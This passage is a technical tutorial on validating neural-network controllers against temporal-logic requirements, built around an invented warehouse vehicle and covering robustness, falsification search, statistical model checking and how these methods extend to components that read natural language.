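# Testing learned controllers against formal specifications, and how far the methods reach when a component reads natural language

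## Learned controllers, simulated runs and the claims a test can support

A controller is the part of a machine that repeatedly turns measurements into commands. Thermostats, cruise controls and autopilots all contain one. For most of the history of control engineering, people derived the controller's rule from equations describing the machine. A learned controller is trained instead and is usually a neural network, so nobody has written down the rule it follows. To check such a controller, engineers run it in a simulator and compare each recorded run with a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. They may search for a run that breaks the requirement, which is called falsification, or sample runs at random to estimate how often the requirement fails, which is called statistical model checking.

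### The closed loop

In *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan use three models to describe a controlled machine. The plant is the physical part, such as an engine or a patient's body. The controller is the software. The environment is whatever acts on these from outside, such as gusts of wind, the driver of the car ahead, or the meals a diabetic patient eats while using an insulin pump. Together they form a closed loop, because each command changes the plant and sensors send measurements of the changed plant back to the controller.

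Disturbances are outside influences and sensor errors, and their effects can build up in a loop. If a vehicle brakes a little late, the next measurement comes from a worse position, and so does the one after that. Testing a network on separate inputs, as people test image classifiers, misses this buildup.

Take a warehouse vehicle that carries pallets along an aisle where people also walk. It is an invented example, and it will recur. Three quantities describe it: the distance *d* to the nearest person in metres, the speed *v* in metres per second, and the time *t* in seconds. Ten times a second a neural network π sets the acceleration *a*. With a time step δ of 0.1 seconds, one turn of the loop is:

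```
a      = π(d + n, v)
next d = d − (v + w) · δ
next v = v + a · δ
```

Here *n* is the error of the distance sensor, at most 0.1 metres either way. The person's walking speed toward the vehicle is *w*, which is at most 1.5 metres per second and is negative when the person walks away. The motor keeps *v* between 0 and 2 and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. A run lasts 60 seconds, or 600 steps, and starts with one person at least 10 metres away. The requirement is that the vehicle never moves faster than 0.5 metres per second while a person is within 2 metres.

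A hand-written rule can meet this requirement. Slowing from 2 to 0.5 metres per second takes about three quarters of a second, during which the gap between the vehicle and an approaching person shrinks by roughly 2 metres. With a margin for sensor error and one late step, it is enough to brake fully whenever the measured distance is below 4.5 metres. But the vehicle would then stop for everyone within that distance, including people walking away from it, and would deliver very little in a busy aisle, which is a reason to try training a network instead.

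### What training changes

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The network drives the simulated vehicle, a reward function scores each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total score. An engineer might reward progress along the aisle and subtract a penalty for speed near people. A penalty discourages a behavior without prohibiting it, so a network can reach a high total score while breaking the requirement once in ten thousand runs. Training produces a policy, a function from observations to actions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a major shift for software testing, because the program's logic is learned rather than coded.

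*An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) offers some evidence of how this affects engineering practice. It compares 31 traditional controllers with 31 AI-enabled ones, all built in Simulink, a block-diagram tool that is standard in the car and aerospace industries. In its example of a motor controller, a learned block replaces the control law and the rest of the diagram is unchanged. Across the sample, the blocks that enforce limits, such as one that caps a current, are largely absent from the AI-enabled models, although the 13 practitioners surveyed expected to find them. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that safety is now handled in training rather than in the visible structure. Their models come from open repositories, including vendor examples and competition benchmarks, so industrial controllers may well keep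 more of their limits. Where these blocks are missing, an inspector cannot find the part of the diagram that keeps the vehicle under 0.5 metres per second and has to examine the controller's behaviour instead.

### Testing from outside, in a simulator

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) adopts a definition in which a system is a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The second condition usually applies to learned controllers. The engineer has every weight of the network, but cannot tell from a list of a million weights when the vehicle will brake. So the tester supplies inputs and observes the outputs.

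Corso and colleagues write this as **s** = *f*(**x**). For the warehouse vehicle, **x** holds the starting distance and speed, 600 values of *w* and 600 values of *n*. The simulator *f* returns the trace **s**, the record of *d* and *v* at every step. With the vehicle and the simulator fixed, **x** determines everything that happens. Trying every **x** is infeasible because even if the person could only walk at full speed toward the vehicle or away from it at each step, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to move.

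The reasons for simulating are mostly practical. Testers may not drive a partly tested vehicle at pedestrians to see whether it stops. Late in development, failures can also be so rare that a real test fleet would seldom encounter one. Simulated runs are cheap and exactly repeatable, and they let testers record quantities that are hard to measure on the physical machine. However, every result describes the simulator, and applies to the warehouse only as far as the simulator resembles it.

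### Four activities and their claims

Engineers do four different things under the name of checking a controller against a requirement, and the claims that come out differ in strength.

| Activity | Claim if it succeeds | Position if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | No run of the model breaks the requirement | Undecided, unless a violation turns up on the way |
| Falsification | Here is a run that breaks it | Undecided |
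| Statistical model checking | Violations are rarer than *p*, with stated confidence | Evidence that they are not, or a need for more runs |
| Runtime monitoring | This run has, or has not, broken it | Undecided until more of the run has passed |

A proof covers every starting state and every disturbance that the model allows. The common technique is reachability analysis, which tracks a whole set of states instead of a single run. At each step, the tool computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in, then checks whether that region includes any unsafe states. The region is built to be larger than the set of states the system can actually reach, so if it includes an unsafe state, a real run may or may not reach that state, and the result is inconclusive.

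For small controllers this now works fairly well. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) ran their method on 12 standard benchmark problems. The requirement holds in eight of them, and the method certified six of those eight. A cruise control with six state variables and a network of five 20-unit layers took half a second. No tool in their comparison could settle a quadrotor problem with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking problem with only four. The warehouse vehicle has two state variables, so it looks like a fair candidate for proof, although its 600 steps are far more than the 10 to 50 in these benchmarks.

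Verification becomes much harder when a camera replaces the distance sensor. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out that there is no known way to describe mathematically which images the real world could produce from a given position. They replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates images from the state, and proved properties of the combined system. One of their test cases is an emergency brake whose state is again just distance and speed, with nearly the same motion equations as the warehouse vehicle and a stopped obstacle in place of the person. For one version of the controller, they divided the possible states into 10,000 cells, of which 3,868 were neither proved safe nor shown to fail. Akinwande and colleagues have since reduced that number to 2,752. Cai and colleagues note that even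 a proved cell is safe only for images the generator can produce.

Falsification needs only one starting state and one sequence of disturbances that together break the requirement. Anyone can check the result by rerunning the simulator on the same input. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan consider it inconclusive, while Corso and colleagues hold that confidence in the system grows as further sampling turns up no failure. The two positions are partly compatible, but a search that steers toward dangerous situations does not encounter them as often as the system would in the real world, so the confidence is hard to quantify. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods also tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most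 likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored.

To estimate how often something goes wrong, a tester also needs a probability distribution over the disturbances. A tester using falsification only needs to know that people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, but statistical model checking also requires specifying how often they walk that fast and how often they walk toward the vehicle. The tester then simulates a finite number of runs and tests whether the probability of meeting the requirement reaches a chosen threshold. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, explain how to set the risk of a wrong answer in either direction beforehand. The method requires only that the system can run and that every source of variation has a probability. A typical result would be that fewer than one run in a thousand breaks the requirement, with 95 percent confidence. The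 result no longer applies if the distribution changes, for example from a quiet night shift to a shift change.

Of the four methods, runtime monitoring supports the narrowest claim, but it is the only one whose claim can be directly about the real machine. A monitor follows a single run as it unfolds and can work without a model of the system. In the scheme described in Bollig's *Runtime Verification* (2026), it returns true, false or inconclusive. For the warehouse vehicle, one step with *d* below 2 and *v* above 0.5 makes the verdict permanently false. The monitor can return true only after the full 60 seconds, because the vehicle could still break the requirement in the last second. On the physical vehicle, the monitor has only the measured distance, which can be off by 0.1 metres, so its verdict can be wrong when the vehicle is near the 2-metre line.

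### What it means to validate

Engineers often distinguish verification, proving that a system meets its requirements, from validation, making sure it serves its purpose where people will use it. Corso and colleagues take this distinction from a NASA handbook and note that many of the same algorithms serve both. In *Algorithms for Validation*, Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues use "validation" to cover techniques from several fields. From here on, validating a system means giving grounds for relying on it under stated conditions of use. Any of the four activities can supply such grounds.

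A proof applies only under its stated conditions. Suppose someone proves the requirement for the warehouse vehicle as described above, with one person who starts at least 10 metres away. A worker then steps out from behind a rack 2.5 metres ahead of the vehicle while it is travelling at full speed. No controller with those brakes could meet the requirement. The proof is still correct, but it is no reason to rely on the vehicle in that aisle.

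### Three places where language enters

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe vehicles, drones and robots that now contain language models or vision-language models. In such a machine, information passes from the sensors through perception and planning to a physical action, and meaning or uncertainty can get lost at each step. A good benchmark score for the model alone therefore does not establish that the whole machine behaves correctly. Zheng and colleagues also consider it problematic to extend formal proof to an entire model of this kind, which is large, produces random outputs and accepts open-ended inputs.

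Suppose the warehouse vehicle gets a language model that turns free-form speech into a destination and a target speed, while the neural network π still sets the acceleration. Language can then enter as an **instruction**, such as a worker saying, "Take this to bay four, and go easy, we have visitors today." The tester's **x** now contains a sentence as well as about 1,200 numbers.

Language can also be an **observation**. A vision-language model might describe a camera frame as "two people kneeling by the rack", or the camera might capture a handwritten sign about a wet floor. This text changes as the vehicle moves, so the simulator has to produce plausible words at every step, much as the image generator of Cai and colleagues has to produce plausible pictures.

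Language can also be the **plan or action** that a model produces. For example, a model may write "wait until the crossing is clear, then continue slowly", and other software must then convert "slowly" into metres per second for the motor. Vision-language-action models skip the written plan and turn camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot actions. For a software agent with no body, the text itself may be the action, such as a command that deletes a file.

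Falsification and statistical model checking were designed for numerical inputs like *w* and *n*, which have a known range and perhaps a known distribution. A spoken sentence has no obvious range or distribution. Can these methods still validate a system whose behaviour depends on whatever people say to it? If only in part, which of their claims still hold, and under what conditions of use?

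## Writing a requirement as a temporal-logic formula with a margin

Each of the four activities compares runs with a requirement, so the requirement needs exactly one meaning for every possible run. English sentences often leave some cases undecided. For example, if the vehicle must slow down within two seconds of meeting a person, it is unclear how to judge a run in which it meets one in the last second. A temporal-logic formula settles such questions before anyone starts the simulator. In signal temporal logic, a tester can also calculate how narrowly a run passed or failed, and most methods of searching for failures rely on that number.

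### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) deals in propositions, which are either true or false at each step of a run. For the warehouse vehicle, let *near* be true when a person is within 2 metres, and *fast* when the vehicle is moving at more than 0.5 metres per second. A labelling function goes through the trace and decides which propositions are true at each step. Formulas combine propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators. Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas:

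| Formula | Holds at step *i* when |
|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | there is a step *i* + 1, and φ holds there |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at step *i* or at some later step |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds at step *i* and at every later step |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some step *j*, no earlier than *i*, and φ holds at every step from *i* up to the one before *j* |

"If φ then ψ", written φ → ψ, is shorthand for ¬φ ∨ ψ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step. The vehicle's original requirement becomes G ¬(*near* ∧ *fast*). The formula ¬*moving* U *clear* requires the vehicle to stand still until a crossing is clear, and a trace violates it if the crossing never clears.

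These definitions are for runs that end, whereas standard LTL assumes that a run goes on forever. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, uses the finite version because training episodes stop at a fixed step. In this version, X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, and "eventually *delivered*" is false if the run stops one step before the delivery.

Time in LTL is measured in steps rather than seconds. An LTL formula also has the same truth value whether a vehicle passes a person at 0.51 or 2 metres per second, because *fast* is true in both cases.

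### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that STL differs from LTL because it applies to continuous signals and its operators carry explicit time bounds. STL replaces bare propositions with predicates of the form *f* ≥ 0, where *f* is a function of the measured quantities. For example, "at least 2 metres from a person" is written *d* − 2 ≥ 0, where *d* is the distance to the person in metres. The formula F[0,2] φ means that φ holds at some moment between now and two seconds from now.

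Since every predicate contains a number, the verdict can be a number as well. Fainekos and Pappas (2006), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, worked this out for sampled traces and metric temporal logic, which adds time bounds to LTL. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, extended it to continuous time, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated it for STL. The calculation begins with the predicates and works outward through the formula. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time *t*:

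```
f ≥ 0          f at time t
not φ          −ρ(φ, t)
φ and ψ        the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
φ or ψ         the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
φ → ψ          the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
G[a,b] φ       the minimum of ρ(φ, t') for t' from t+a to t+b
F[a,b] φ       the maximum of ρ(φ, t') for t' from t+a to t+b
φ U[a,b] ψ     the maximum, for t' from t+a to t+b, of the smaller of
               ρ(ψ, t') and the minimum of ρ(φ, t'') for t'' from t to t'
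```

The robustness of a whole trace is the formula's robustness value at time 0. An "always" formula takes the lowest score over the times it covers, and an "eventually" formula takes the highest.

The definition is sound, meaning that a trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. This follows from the recursion, since the smaller of two numbers is positive only when both are, and the larger is positive when either is. Conventions differ when the robustness is zero. Donzé and Maler count it as satisfaction, while Fainekos and Pappas leave it undecided because a value on the boundary may belong to either side. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) also treats it as inconclusive.

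Donzé and Maler state that if a trace has robustness *r*, any other trace whose predicate values stay within |*r*| of the original at every moment gets the same verdict. For example, a vehicle's distance sensor might have an error of at most 0.1 metres. If a monitor uses the measured distances to calculate a robustness above 0.1 for "always at least 2 metres away", the true distances also satisfy the formula.

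For ordinary predicates, a small change in the trace causes only a small change in robustness. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves this from the fact that taking a minimum or maximum never magnifies a difference. A search can therefore use falling robustness as a sign that it is getting closer to a violation, provided that small changes to the input also produce small changes in the trace.

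### Two formulas for the warehouse vehicle

Take two further requirements. The vehicle should always stay at least 2 metres from a person, and whenever a person is within 5 metres, its speed should fall below 0.5 metres per second within 2 seconds:

```
A:  G[0,60] (d ≥ 2)
B:  G[0,58] (d ≤ 5 → F[0,2] (v < 0.5))
```

The outer interval in Formula B ends at 58 seconds because the run lasts 60 seconds, and if a person appeared later, the vehicle would have less than its allotted two seconds. Fainekos and Pappas calculate how long a trace must be by adding the upper ends of the nested intervals, here 58 + 2 = 60 seconds.

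To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a run lasts 6 seconds and the simulator records it once a second. The bounds then shrink to G[0,6] and G[0,4]. The person walks toward the vehicle for two seconds, then backs away slowly as it brakes.

| *t* | *d* | *v* | A: *d* − 2 | *d* − 5 | Best 0.5 − *v* in the next 2 s | B: larger of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | −1.5 | 5.0 |
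| 1 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | | | |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | | | |

The robustness of A is the smallest number in its column, 0.4, so the run satisfies A by a margin of 40 centimetres. The robustness of B is −0.1 because the person is already within 5 metres at second 2, and the vehicle is still moving at 0.6 metres per second two seconds later.

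No controller can guarantee formula A, because a person can walk up to a parked vehicle. A run that violates A may therefore not reflect a fault in the network. The original requirement avoids this problem by limiting the vehicle's speed near people rather than their distance from it.

The 0.4 for A is exact. If the person had been just under 40 centimetres closer throughout, the run would still have passed. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the recursion gives the exact margin for satisfied formulas that contain only "and" and "always". With "or" and "eventually", it can understate the margin but never overstates it. In one of their examples, a signal stays at 0 and the formula requires it always to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move almost 2 units in either direction without breaking the requirement, but the recursion gives a margin of 1.

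Robustness in this sense also does not measure how close a run came to missing a deadline. Under formula B, a vehicle that immediately brakes to 0.3 metres per second scores the same as one that reaches that speed after 1.9 seconds. Donzé and Maler also define time robustness, which measures how much earlier or later the threshold crossings could happen without changing the verdict.

### A published requirement for a neural network

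Researchers use the same notation for real benchmarks. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe the models in a yearly competition for falsification tools. In one of them, a neural network holds a levitating magnet at a position that the user sets. *Ref* is the position the user asks for, between 1 and 3, and *Pos* is where the magnet is. The requirement is:

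```
G[1,37] ( |Pos − Ref| > α + β|Ref|
          → F[0,2] G[0,1] ¬( α + β|Ref| ≤ |Pos − Ref| ) )

α = 0.005,  β = 0.03
```

|*Pos* − *Ref*| is the magnet's error. The quantity α + β|*Ref*| is the tolerance, a fixed 0.005 plus 3 percent of the requested position, which comes to 0.065 when *Ref* is 2. The first line therefore describes a moment when the magnet is outside its tolerance. In the second line, the part after ¬ says that the error is at least as large as the tolerance, so with the "not" in front it means that the magnet is inside. G[0,1] extends this to a full second, and F[0,2] requires that second to begin within two seconds from now. G[1,37] applies the whole implication at every moment from second 1 to second 37. Adding the nested bounds gives 37 + 2 + 1 = 40, the length of a run.

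Suppose *Ref* jumps from 1 to 2 while the magnet is at 1. The error is 1, so the magnet is outside its tolerance by 0.935. If the magnet then settles and its error peaks at 0.04 during the best full second that starts in time, the right-hand side has robustness 0.065 − 0.04 = 0.025. The implication's robustness is the larger of −0.935 and 0.025, so the controller passes at this moment by 0.025. In the version of the benchmark with freer inputs, jumps in *Ref* must be at least three time units apart, which leaves just enough time for two seconds of settling and one of holding still. Even a perfect controller might fail if *Ref* could jump every second.

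Khandait and colleagues describe the requirement in words as the position eventually stabilizing around the reference. The formula is weaker, because a magnet could leave its tolerance for 1.9 seconds, return for slightly more than one second, and repeat this for the whole run without violating it.

### Implications whose condition never occurs

Suppose the person in the warehouse never comes closer than 10 metres to the vehicle. The vehicle can drive at full speed for the entire minute and still satisfy formula B, because the formula constrains the vehicle only when a person is within 5 metres. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and the run's robustness is at least 5 because *d* − 5 never drops below that. A run in which a person does come within 5 metres can score at most 0.5, because the speed cannot go below zero, so the run that never tests the brakes scores at least ten times as high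 as any run that does.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a simple check for vacuous satisfaction, using a second formula derived from the first. The second formula is true when the condition never occurs. For B, it is G[0,58] ¬(*d* ≤ 5). Any trace that satisfies this formula satisfies B vacuously, and a tester can count such traces separately.

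A learned controller may leave a conditional requirement untested by avoiding the condition that triggers it. Bacchiani illustrates this with FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a hole. The formula also requires that if the agent ever visits a cell labelled *act*, it later visits one labelled *reset*. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through *act* and then *reset*, and the other avoids *act*. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, so the usual statistics cannot distinguish an agent that has learned to reset from one that has learned to avoid *act*.

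Bacchiani's test checks whether a successful trace would still satisfy the formula if *reset* were impossible. If it would, the clause did not affect whether that run satisfied the formula. The clause's vacuity score is the share of successful runs in which this happens.

A vehicle that learns to wait 6 metres from everyone will score high, and this may be what the warehouse operator wants. But its runs are no evidence that it brakes properly inside 5 metres, which matters when someone steps out from behind a rack.

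### Signals on different scales

Minimum and maximum compare numbers without regard to their units. Suppose an engineer adds a routine check to formula A, that the speed never exceeds 2.2 metres per second:

```
G[0,60] (d ≥ 2 ∧ v ≤ 2.2)
```

The motor keeps the speed at or below 2, so this check can never fail. At full speed its margin is 0.2. Two runs that reach full speed therefore both have robustness 0.2, even if the vehicle comes within 3 metres of a person in one and stays at least 8 metres away in the other. Distance affects the robustness of such runs only below 2.2 metres, so the robustness does not show that the first run is more dangerous.

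Khandait and colleagues call this the scale problem and give engine revolutions and road speed as an example. Changing units can also cause it. If *d* is measured in centimetres instead of metres, every distance margin is a hundred times larger, so the 40 centimetres in the table become 40 instead of 0.4. Rewriting *d* ≥ 2 as 2*d* ≥ 4 also doubles the robustness under Donzé and Maler's definition. None of these changes can alter the sign, so the verdict on any single trace remains correct, but they affect the ranking of passing traces, which a search relies on.

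ForeSee, one of the tools in the competition, avoids the comparison. At each "and" or "or", it picks one part of the formula to measure and evaluates the rest as true or false. Khandait and colleagues call the result QB-robustness. If the tool measures the distance in the formula above, the speed check is true and doesn't affect the score, so the two runs score 1 and 6. If it measures the speed, both score 0.2 as before. The method therefore helps only if the tool picks a suitable part, and ForeSee tries different choices during its search.

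### What happens between samples

A simulator records a trace at separate moments, but the requirement usually covers the time between them too. A violation of "always at least 2 metres away" may start and end between two samples. Fainekos and Pappas point out that, in the extreme case where no sample falls between seconds 1 and 2, the formula G[1,2] φ evaluates to true for every signal.

Their solution uses the margin. If a quantity can change by at most *E* between neighbouring samples, and the sampled robustness exceeds *E*, the continuous signal also satisfies the formula, as long as the samples line up with the formula's time bounds. The warehouse vehicle and a person can approach each other at no more than 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 metres per second. At ten samples a second, *E* is 0.35 metres, so a sampled robustness of 0.4 for formula A is enough to show that the continuous signal satisfies it.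 At one sample a second, as in the table, *E* is 3.5 metres, so a robustness of 0.4 is too small to show this.

The sampling rate also changes the result for formula B. If the vehicle and the person move steadily between the rows of the table, a record with ten samples a second gives a robustness of −0.14 instead of −0.1, because the person crosses the 5-metre line shortly before second 2.

*Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) criticizes this approach for needing strong assumptions about how smooth the signals are. Such assumptions are easy to defend for the distance between two slow-moving bodies, but they do not hold for a quantity that can jump, such as the magnet's reference position.

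Under "eventually", sampling can instead miss the moment that satisfies the requirement, so the tool reports a violation that did not happen. FalCAuN, another competition tool, reported such false violations. It learns a finite-state approximation of the system, which requires dividing both time and signal values into discrete steps. Its current version also considers the highest and lowest values between samples, which removes the error as long as the formula has no nested temporal operators.

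One requirement in the competition has three nested operators. It concerns a line of five cars, and *y*₄ and *y*₅ are the positions of the last two:

```
G[0,65] F[0,30] G[0,5] (y5 − y4 ≥ 8)
```

The formula requires that, at every moment in the first 65 seconds, a five-second stretch with a gap of at least 8 begins within the next 30 seconds. FalCAuN sampled this model every five seconds. If the gap is wide enough from second 2 to second 8 but too narrow at seconds 0 and 10, the model's output contains a qualifying stretch, but the sampled trace does not, because only the sample at second 5 shows a wide enough gap. When the organisers replayed the submitted inputs through an independent checker, it did not confirm FalCAuN's results for this formula. Khandait and colleagues write that they had expected this to some degree.

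### Requirements that a formula cannot express

An STL formula applies to a single trace, so it cannot express a claim about a population of runs, such as "fewer than one run in a thousand breaks the requirement". Donzé and Maler note that even in a probabilistic setting, each behaviour either satisfies the formula or does not, and the probability belongs to the set of behaviours. A tester who wants a probability therefore needs statistical model checking, which uses the formula only to judge each sampled run.

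The same limit rules out requirements that compare runs. A warehouse operator might want the vehicle to brake no later for a person in dark clothing than for one in a bright vest, or to drive the same way whichever of two equivalent instructions it receives. Checking either requirement takes at least two traces. One workaround is to simulate two vehicles side by side, record both in a single trace, and write a formula about the difference between them.

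Some requirements about a single run are awkward to express too. Basic STL predicates use values from one moment at a time, so "slower than a second ago" requires an extra operator that shifts a signal in time. Donzé and Maler mention this operator, and their software supports it. The logic also cannot express what a signal approaches but never reaches. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a quantity that decays toward 0 forever but never satisfies "eventually at or below 0".

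Words such as "careful" are harder to formalise. Every STL predicate is a function of measured signals, and the warehouse vehicle measures only distance and speed. An engineer could define careful driving as staying below 1 metre per second within 5 metres of a person. A colleague might instead choose gentle braking, or extra distance from anyone carrying a load, which would need a sensor that recognises loads. Each definition gives a formula whose robustness has the correct sign, but a vehicle could satisfy the engineer's formula by a large margin and still alarm the worker who asked it to be careful.

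## Falsification: searching for a run that breaks the requirement

Robustness turns the search for a failure into a minimisation problem. The tester looks for inputs with lower and lower robustness until one has a value below zero. That input is a counterexample, and the search can stop.

### The loop

The roughly 1,200 numbers in the warehouse vehicle's full input are too many to search well. Testers usually reduce each signal to a few control points, evenly spaced in time, and let the simulator fill in the rest as flat steps or a smooth curve. The search then repeats these steps:

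1. An optimiser proposes a value for each control point.
2. The simulator expands the values into full signals and runs the system.
3. A monitor computes the robustness of the trace.
4. If the robustness is negative, the search returns the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise the optimiser records the input with its score and proposes another, until it has used up its budget of simulations.

In symbols, the search tries to minimise ρ(φ, *f*(**x**)), where **x** now holds only the control points. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain that this is difficult because the nested minimums and maximums give the score sharp kinks, and a complex system adds many local minima. Most tools therefore use methods that need only the score, not its slope. The usual measure of their efficiency is the number of simulations they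 run, since simulations usually take up most of the computation.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's network has learned to brake too late. It drives at full speed until the measured distance falls below 3.5 metres, then brakes fully. It could have learned this if most people in the training runs stood still, because 3.5 metres is enough distance to brake for someone who isn't moving. The requirement is still that the vehicle travels at no more than 0.5 metres per second while a person is within 2 metres. At each step, the requirement's robustness is the larger of *d* − 2 and 0.5 − *v*.

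To keep the arithmetic short, assume a run lasts 10 seconds and the sensor is exact. The vehicle starts at full speed with the person 20 metres away. The person's speed *w* toward the vehicle has two control points, one for each half of the run.

| Run | *w*, first 5 s | *w*, last 5 s | Tightest moment | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | *d* = 2.32, *v* = 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.0 | *d* = 5.00, *v* = 2.0 | 3.00 |
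| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | *d* = 2.02, *v* = 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | *d* = 1.74, *v* = 0.6 | −0.10 |

In run 2 the optimiser moves the person away from the vehicle, and the score goes up. It then reverses direction and gets a near miss, and another step the same way produces a violation. If it had instead changed the first control point from 0 to 1, the score would have stayed at 0.32, because the person would only have met the vehicle sooner. A search has to discover which numbers affect the score, which is easy when there are only two.

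The reduction to control points also hides failures. In this version nobody can stop and turn round within a second, so a network that fails only when someone does so would pass every run.

One requirement in the yearly ARCH competition for falsification tools is that a car that has just shifted into first gear must stay in it for 2.5 seconds. According to Khandait and colleagues, a tool called ConBO-LS found no violation in ten attempts with smooth input curves. With step-shaped inputs, for the same car and requirement, it found one in all ten attempts, after about 10 simulations on average.

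### Choosing the next input

Optimisers differ mainly in how much computation they use to choose the next run. Simulated annealing uses very little, because it changes the current input at random and keeps any change that lowers the score. Early on it also keeps some changes that raise the score, which lets it escape a local minimum. Evolution strategies draw a batch of inputs at a time, then shift and stretch the region they draw from toward the inputs with the lowest scores. They suit requirements that fail only when several inputs take certain values together, such as high throttle with low brake. Both approaches work best with a fast simulator, since they may need hundreds of runs.

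If each simulation takes minutes, it is worth choosing inputs more carefully. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict the robustness of every untried input, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then runs an input whose predicted robustness is low or whose uncertainty is large. ConBO-LS does this after an initial sample of 100 inputs. It also searches for violations of all the system's requirements at once, because an input that nearly breaks one may be informative about another.

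A surrogate is a fast imitation of the whole system, learned from recorded runs. ARIsTEO, another competitor, uses one because its developers had in mind models that take hours to simulate once. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes FlexiFal, which trains either a neural network or a decision tree as the surrogate. With a neural network, the tester can use attack algorithms developed to fool image classifiers. A counterexample for the surrogate may not be one for the system, so FlexiFal replays it in the original simulator. If the run meets the requirement there, the tool adds a constraint that excludes that input and searches again. Kundu and colleagues name the computation needed to build the network as a limitation and offer the decision tree as an option that needs less.

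All of these methods fix the whole input before the run starts. With reinforcement learning, an agent can choose the disturbance during the run. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent observes the system's latest output, picks the next input value and receives a reward calculated from the requirement. If the trace violates the formula when the episode's time runs out, the algorithm returns the sequence of inputs. Otherwise, the agent starts another episode with what it has learned. This should help with failures that depend on timing. In the warehouse, the agent could learn to have the person stand still until the vehicle is 4 metres away and then walk toward it.

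CRLFal, a recent version of the idea, first entered the competition in 2026. It is hard to tell from the robustness of an unfinished run which of the agent's choices brought a violation closer, so CRLFal calculates at each step how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation and rewards the agent for that contribution.

Two competitors search through something other than inputs. One of them, ForeSee, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, to explore which part of the formula its QB-robustness should measure. It uses an evolution strategy to lower the resulting score.

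FalCAuN searches a finite-state approximation of the system that allows only a few input values, such as a throttle of 0, 50 or 100. A model checker exhaustively searches the paths through the approximation for one that breaks the requirement. A tester can reuse the approximation for other requirements, so building it is worthwhile when one system has many.

Most of these methods rely on the robustness score changing when the input changes. Gears take only whole-number values, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues observe that robustness for some gear requirements stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, across many inputs. On such a plateau, an optimiser has no more guidance than random search.

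### Searching for the most probable failure

Run 4 broke the warehouse requirement with a person walking toward the vehicle at 0.8 metres per second. A search for the lowest possible robustness would continue to a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, where robustness is −0.30. The slower case may be more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix first, because people walk at that speed more often.

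Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, build this preference into the search. They note that in many settings a tester can almost always force a failure. An oncoming car, for example, can swerve into the vehicle's lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid the crash. Their method needs a probability model for the disturbances, and it looks for the most likely path that ends in a failure:

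```
maximise     p(x0 | s0) · p(x1 | s1) · ... · p(xT−1 | sT−1)
subject to   the last state sT is a failure
```

Here *s* is the state of the simulation and *x* the disturbance at each step. A reinforcement-learning agent picks the disturbances and collects this reward:

```
R_E            if the run ends in a failure
−(miss)        if the run ends without one
log p(x | s)   at every earlier step
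```

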